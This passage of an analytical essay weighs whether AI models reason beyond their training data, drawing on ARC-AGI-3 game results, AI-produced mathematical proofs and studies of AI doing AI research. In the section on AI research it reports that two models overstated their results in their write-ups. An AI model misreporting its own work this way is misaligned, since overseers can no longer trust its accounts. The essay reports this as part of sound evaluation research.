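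Better memory doesn't explain everything, though. Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person, and GPT-6 Astra did far better than Sol when both used the standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize told OpenAI that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that companies can be compared fairly. ARC Prize now publishes scores with and without those settings, which seems the right solution, since users will normally have the model's memory features switched on.

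Some harnesses supply much more than memory. The technical report describes one from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Its builders had designed it around a few of the public games and included their own knowledge of what tends to work, so they had done part of the generalizing themselves.

The harness that Zeng and colleagues built is harder to classify. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With no change to the weights, it scored about 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran a second model on games that scored below 80% and kept the better result. The public games are also the easier ones, and according to the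 technical report, a harness can score 100% on them just by replaying human moves. But the instruction to write down a hypothesis and test it is general advice, and it apparently let models that had done very badly work out complete sets of rules. Those models were better at learning new rules than their official scores suggested.

### How unfamiliar the games were

In one of the games, GPT-6 Astra had to operate coloured mechanisms that grow, shrink and turn. It invented a shorthand for them and wrote notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for the next three changes. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules, then patrol movements. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

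When its reasoning was carried over between moves, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is hard to explain by surface shortcuts like those Beger and colleagues found. A wrong rule can still give the right answer to a picture puzzle that requires only one answer, but in these games it will usually lead to wasted moves, and the next level uses the same mechanism in a different arrangement.

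The result rules out the simplest form of retrieval, because ARC Prize kept the test games hidden and no text could have contained their solutions. Whether it rules out more depends on whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, which ARC Prize's analysis of the model doesn't cover. ARC Prize had warned in its technical report in the spring that developers could generate large numbers of games like those in the test, as they probably had done with the picture puzzles. It said that official scores should discount such training as far as possible, but nobody can do this if the company hasn't disclosed the training.

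In the published scores, Astra reached 96.7% with its memory features on, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". A sceptic could say that a model that wins at strange games with hardly any deliberation has probably played many like them. But the model still wrote notes between moves, which may have served the same purpose as a reasoning trace. The games might also be easy for a very capable model, since members of the public were able to finish them.

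The competition's entries run offline on open models, so their training is easier to examine. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for the games. Its agents tried short runs of moves, then recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The system did not update any weights in response to the test games, so whatever it learned about a particular game came from playing it. However, one of Frieder's two selected submissions used weights from earlier reinforcement learning, and the system could record agents' play for this kind of training, so general practice at such games may have helped.

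The recombination claim is consistent with these results if "recombination" is broad enough. Objects, walls, rotation and pursuit are familiar ideas, and a game with new rules can still consist of them. But a model that can work out which familiar ideas apply in a game nobody has described to it, and combine them more efficiently than most people do, has a much looser limit than the one Zhao and colleagues inferred from their letter puzzles. ARC Prize accepts that Astra meets the goal it had set for the test but declines to call the model generally intelligent, noting that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings.

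### Mathematics that nobody had solved

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proofs a computer can check.

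The figure of 4,000 is useful because reports of famous successes seldom include a count of the failures. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. A single prompt gives a person little opportunity to supply the decisive idea, so most of these results probably owe little to human guidance beyond the choice of problem. The model had limits, since it made no progress on the rest, but the same success rate on open problems would be extraordinary for a mathematician.

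The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, except a well-understood series, lie on one straight line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) also confirmed a wider version of the result and a shorter version of the proof, which was 76,000 lines long and appeared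 five days after the first.

Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what a model can do with an expert steering it. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would have chosen the successful approach by itself, the step where a defender of the coverage thesis would expect it to struggle.

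Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had been trying to settle since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The statement concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many more products, about 2.4 billion billion for a table with 20 rows. A shortcut gives the determinant of a table that size in only a few thousand operations. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As tables grow, the number of additions and multiplications it needs rises faster than any fixed power of their size.

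These results refute the absolute claim if "coverage" means that the training data contained a solution to the problem, or to one just like it, because no such solution existed. They are consistent with a weaker claim that the training data must cover only the elementary steps, but that requirement would hardly limit human mathematicians either.

The interesting version, between these two, is whether a proof contains an idea found in no earlier paper or only combines known techniques in a new way. Lean can verify that a proof is correct but can't measure its originality. Specialists will have to judge that by reading the proofs, and they may disagree, as mathematicians also do about each other's ideas. Even if every technique turned out to be old, the proofs would still combine them in a way that people had failed to find.

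### Counterexamples and proofs

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers looked for a pattern in what models could solve. OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems, and Gowers called the solutions "extraordinarily impressive". He noted that nearly all the most famous successes were counterexamples rather than proofs, including those to the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture.

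One of the August results concerns networks of points in which a line joins every pair and each line has one of a fixed number of colours. With enough points, three of them must form a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. Six points are enough for two colours, and seventeen for three. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as colours are added. A colouring with no such triangle shows that a given number of points is too small, which is why Gowers groups this result with the counterexamples.

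Gowers explains why it is hard to define what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov's theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This means that some number N exists beyond which there are no exceptions, so one could call N a counterexample to the statement that exceptions never stop. But the work of the proof is in showing that an arbitrary large odd number is a sum of three primes, not in searching for N. Gowers therefore counts a result as a counterexample only if the mathematician's work consists in finding a suitable object.

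If models were better at finding counterexamples than at proofs, the coverage thesis could easily explain why. A model can propose thousands of objects that resemble known ones, and a test can reject those that fail. This is close to Kambhampati's recommendation to have models generate ideas and a separate program check them, and it requires no long chain of reasoning. However, Gowers recognized in August that models could also prove difficult statements, and he expected any pattern to become outdated quickly. Any weakness at proofs had ended by November, about three months later, when the two most celebrated results were the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. The second is the claim that no short calculation of a certain kind exists, so finding a single object can't prove it.

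Gowers also argued that models couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then produce a huge number of results. OpenAI's October manuscripts came fairly close to that, but the model made no progress on nine problems in ten. Those failures are better evidence about coverage than the successes, because researchers could check whether the unsolved problems have anything in common.

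### Research on AI itself

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain respectively, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

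Models for which the idea was new got little of its benefit, and models that had it in their training data got more, as the coverage thesis predicts. But the second pair of models was also newer and presumably more capable in general, so the comparison can't separate knowledge of the method from other changes. A bigger problem for the thesis is that even these models didn't come close to reproducing the full benefit, as they should have if training coverage were the main limit. Something else held them back, perhaps the difficulty of designing experiments and interpreting results that are noisy and slow to arrive.

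Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not yet published, so the findings could not have been in the training data. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the agents succeeded at the part of the work that a computer can check immediately.

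Both studies tested models that have since fallen behind. Sol is still a useful case because OpenAI reports that it also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks that had defeated mathematicians, yet it got only 15% of the way to a method that AI researchers had recently found. Neither solution was in its training data, so the critics need something other than novelty to explain the difference.

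### The reply from checkable fields

The critics' best explanation is that mathematics, programming and games are checkable. In *ARC-AGI-3* (spring 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate a field when the base model knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The Foundation concludes that AI reasoning "is tied to" the model's knowledge, whereas human reasoning is not, and that the models still depend on training for particular tasks, although this training now uses chains of reasoning instead of answers.

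Exact feedback helps both during training, where it provides far denser practice than human writing could, and during use, where it filters out mistakes. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 300 attempts with a reliable checker give it a 95% chance of producing an answer known to be right. Without a checker, the user has 300 answers, about three of them correct, and can't tell which ones are.

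The filter matters even more for long arguments. Without it, a model that gets each line right 99.99% of the time would have about one chance in 2,000 of writing a 76,000-line proof without an error. Lean catches each mistake at the line where it occurs, so the model can try again. An essay on history or a plan for a hospital has no equivalent check, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to what the same model can do in such fields.

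This reply is a good account of where models do well, and it fits the difference between Sol's conjecture and its research task, though not neatly. Epoch AI's task also had a measurable outcome, since the models could train something and see how much it improved. That feedback was slow, expensive and noisy, whereas a proof checker can respond to every line. If the critics mean that models do better the cheaper and more exact the feedback is, their hypothesis is reasonable, but they should state it before seeing the results.

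It also supports a different claim from the coverage thesis. A checker can't reward a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one exists, so the model still had to go from the practice problems it was rewarded for solving to a much harder one. The checker explains how the model could practise so much and recover from mistakes. To explain the remaining step, a defender of the thesis has to say that the proof was somehow within range of the practice. That is close to the soft-boundary view, with feedback determining how far the boundary moves.

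The reply therefore works best against optimists who infer from the November proofs that models can now reason equally well about anything. The research results, though few, count against this large assumption, and the models that did well on picture puzzles but failed at games show that success in one field doesn't automatically carry over even to neighbouring ones.

### Predictions on which the two sides differ

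The list of 4,000 problems would allow a good test of the coverage thesis. Mathematicians could rate each problem for difficulty and for how closely its likely solution resembles published methods. They would have to do this before seeing the outcomes or solutions, because a method tends to look obvious afterwards. If, among equally difficult problems, similarity to published methods predicted which 372 the model made progress on, the thesis would gain its first strong support from real mathematics. If only difficulty mattered, the thesis would explain little in this field.

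A developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their reinforcement learning included ARC-style games, then test both on the hidden games. Critics should expect the copy trained without ARC-style games to fall back towards the scores of spring 2026, while a soft-boundary theorist should expect it to lose some efficiency but still finish most games. Testing both copies on games with a different interface, perhaps text or sound, would also help, since practice with coloured grids could hardly have covered that.

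ARC Prize's next test may measure originality more directly. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to aim it at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. It is uncertain whether the foundation can define a new idea precisely enough to score one. An alternative is to train a model only on mathematics published before a certain year and see whether it can reach results that depended on later ideas. The critics would predict that it reaches only those that combine existing techniques.

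The checkable-fields reply makes the clearest prediction. To test it, researchers could collect questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, such as questions about unpublished findings in history, medicine or AI research, and have experts judge the answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. They would repeat this with each new generation of models. The critics would be right about what the models learn if answers stayed poor while the same models went on proving theorems, and improved only in fields where developers had added practice on that kind of question. If answers instead improved steadily in fields that developers hadn't trained for, reasoning learned in mathematics would be carrying over to subjects where nobody can check it line by line.
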